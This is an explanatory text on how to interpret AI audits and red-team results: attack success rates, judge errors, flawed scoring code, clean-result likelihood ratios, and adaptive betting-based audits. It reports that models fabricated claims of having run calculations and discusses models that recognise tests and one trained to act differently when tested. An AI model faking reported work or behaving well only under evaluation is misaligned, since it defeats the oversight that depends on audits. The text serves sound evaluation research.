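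*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gives an example of confirmation in stages. The researchers looked for responses in which a model claimed to have run a calculation that it had not run. A search for telltale wording flagged 26 responses. Two automated annotators judged them separately and agreed on 25. Two human experts then reviewed ten and confirmed all of them. Counting all 26 would have made the problem look more than twice as common. Ten is a minimum, because the later checks could not find fabrications that the word search had missed.

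How much confirmation a finding needs depends partly on who reads the reports. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents an automated tool for finding defects in benchmarks, argues that missing a real defect is worse than reporting a false one if a person will review the evidence. That is reasonable as long as the reviewer has time to read everything. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recommends stating an automated auditor's false-positive rate alongside the share of faults it finds, and reading every flag it raises on material known to be clean. The two innocent models in the earlier game with saboteurs served as clean material of this kind.

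### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams often report an attack success rate instead of a list of failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a higher rate shows a method is better only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Their example of the first problem is a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The study allowed the older attack only one response to each harmful request, while the new attack sampled 392 and submitted the most promising. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The study therefore didn't show that the new attack was better.

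Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with settings that made its responses more varied. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study achieved 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a new attack should have to beat simple repetition.

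The second problem can arise even when the attacks and the number of attempts are the same. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

In one of their examples, two systems are equally vulnerable, with α = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each but makes different errors. For the first system, t is 0.76 and f is 0.16, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, t is 0.90 and f is 0.30, so the measured rate is 60%. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the second system was less safe. The same mistake can happen when comparing two methods on one system, if the judge makes different errors on single replies and long conversations. Auditors should therefore check the judge's accuracy separately for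 each method.

These objections don't apply to red teaming that aims only to show that a failure exists. If testers can reproduce even one case in which the system gives a customer with a peanut allergy a recipe containing peanuts, they have found a failure, whatever share of their attempts succeeded.

### When the audit itself is faulty

Programming mistakes can produce both false findings and false reassurance. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the mistakes they made while auditing five safety benchmarks with two small models. They altered the benchmark questions and checked whether the models' scores changed only when they should.

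On a test of stereotyping, the evaluation program marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so one model's score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness but indicated an extreme preference for stereotypes. On a test of truthfulness, the program could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong. In two benchmarks, some of the altered questions never reached the part of the program that scored the model, so those alterations could not change the scores. A reader would have mistaken this for stability.

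Li, Fan and Zhuang introduced another mistake while repairing the first ones. The scoring program looked for two answer labels among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and used a default answer instead. Like the earlier mistakes, this one produced plausible numbers, and they noticed it only because they inspected the underlying probabilities after rerunning the audit.

They then applied six checks to the ten combinations of model and benchmark. None could have qualified as confirmed evidence, because they had not fully implemented two of the checks. The study covered only two models and five benchmarks, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. It does show why a second method should not reuse the first one's scoring program. If both methods rely on the program that reads only 44% of the answers, their agreement doesn't confirm the result.

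### Grave and trivial failures

Suppose one method finds ten misspelt ingredients in the supermarket's recipes, and another finds only that the planner recommends hummus to customers with a sesame allergy. The first method has ten times as many findings, all of them true, but the second method's finding is far more important. Scoring a trivial failure as 1 and a grave one as 5 would still favour the first method by 10 to 5. Comparing the methods at each level of severity, starting with the gravest, is safer. As with the rule for matching reports, the auditors should define the levels in advance and have them applied blind.

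Some of what auditors count as failures may not be failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of supposedly harmful requests and found questions such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of ten requests meant to breach OpenAI's rules on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly breach the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. There is little cause for alarm if a system answers most requests like these.

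Severity also affects how much evidence the supermarket needs before it acts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard rule for release decisions: if releasing an unsafe system would be L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the system only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to L. Suppose L is 100 and an unconfirmed report of a dangerous allergy failure has a 5% chance of being true. The odds are 1 to 19, above the limit of 1 to 100, so the supermarket should hold the release until it has investigated. If the report were about a misspelling, L would be far below 1 and the supermarket could go ahead.

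### What a clean result is worth

The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the auditors were to find something. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial exposes a failure if the system's risk is elevated, and q₀ the probability if its risk is acceptable. The chance that n independent trials all come back clean is (1 − q₁)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − q₀)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result,

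[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds of elevated risk before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

Kaur calculated the ratio for 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, assuming the acceptable harm rate is half the elevated rate. The last column of the table applies this ratio to a system that had a 20% chance of elevated risk before the test.

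| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Chance of a clean result at the elevated rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of elevated risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59.4% | 0.77 | 16% |

The same clean result is strong evidence about a common harm but very weak evidence about a rare one. Kaur measures it as 3.78 bits of evidence for the common harm and 0.375 for the rare one, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. To reduce even odds of an elevated harm rate to 1 in 100, a developer would need 915 clean prompts if that rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur assumed these rates because published estimates are scarce.

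The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Benchmark makers often write many prompts from one template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were much more like one another than like the queries. Real attacks may resemble the benchmarks more closely, but Kaur had no large collection of them to compare.

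More skilful testing can give much stronger evidence per trial. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red-teaming campaign exposes harm in 90% of high-risk systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio would be 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, even with the same success rate against high-risk systems. If an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each attack to the last reply, they count as one trial here because they are not independent. To estimate q₁, auditors need to try the procedure on systems known to have the failure, which is another use for planted failures.

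### Several clean results together

Consider a grave failure that has a 20% chance of being present. Three methods each detect it half the time if it is there and never raise false alarms. If their misses are independent, all three miss a present failure with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. The probability that the failure is present after three clean results is

(0.2 × 0.125) / (0.2 × 0.125 + 0.8) = 0.03.

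If the three methods always miss together, the probability that all three miss is still 0.5, and the answer is 0.1/0.9, or 11%, the same as after one clean result.

Most audits probably fall between these extremes. The middle column of the next table uses the common-cause model, with a 30% chance that a shared blind spot hides the failure from every method. Each method still misses the failure half the time overall.

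| Number of clean methods | Independent misses | 30% shared blind spot | Misses always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Requiring confirmation can also make a clean result weaker evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose the supermarket accepts a finding only if at least two of the three methods report it. Even if the methods miss failures independently, a failure that is present will go unconfirmed half the time. After a result of "no confirmed findings", there is still an 11% chance that the failure is present, which is no better than after a clean result from one method. The auditors should therefore tell the supermarket about unconfirmed reports too, because even one means the audit was not clean in the sense used in the table.

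### Systems that recognise tests

A benchmark, a red team and a simulated conversation may all miss the same failure if the system behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Kaur points out that if the system switches to a single policy for tests, combining more tests can reveal only how it behaves under that policy. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment as a result.

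*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The models read records of both and answered questions about where each came from. In a random pair of one test and one real conversation, their answers would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. The models recognised tests from several categories of benchmark, so they may also recognise a benchmark added to an audit.

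However, a model that recognises a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so this can happen. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use suggested that recognition can even make a system look worse than it is.

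One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An auditor in this position would learn more from reviewing records of real use than from running another artificial test, because real use contains no test for the system to recognise.

### Searching on without adding false alarms

Auditors naturally follow up on suspicious results and stop when they have seen enough. With ordinary statistical tests, this produces more false alarms, because an auditor who checks for significance after every reply will eventually find it by chance. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (May 2026), Zhou, Vossler and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets.

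Suppose the supermarket requires at least 95% of replies to be safe for every large group of customers. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the rate for one group is only 70%. Each unsafe reply multiplies the money by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each safe reply multiplies it by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If the system meets the requirement, the auditor cannot expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore declare a failure at £20 with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Three unsafe replies in the first ten would bring the total to about £25, while two would leave it at about £3.

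This guarantee holds even if the auditor switches from customers with nut allergies to those with coeliac disease halfway through, or decides to continue after a disappointing start. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on an AI system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system's accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that did not know the categories learned to concentrate on those with low accuracy and detected failures more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans.

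The method includes a second bet, against the claim that the auditor's search will find a failure. Winning this bet means the system has passed this audit, but it shows that the system is sound for every large group only if the auditor is good enough to find a failing group when there is one. In simulations, auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failing group.

The experiments covered only groups that made up at least 5% of inputs. The auditor also has to sample cases at random from the chosen group, so a red teamer's handpicked attacks do not qualify. Such an audit could miss a failure that affects one customer in 1,000, even if the failure is severe.
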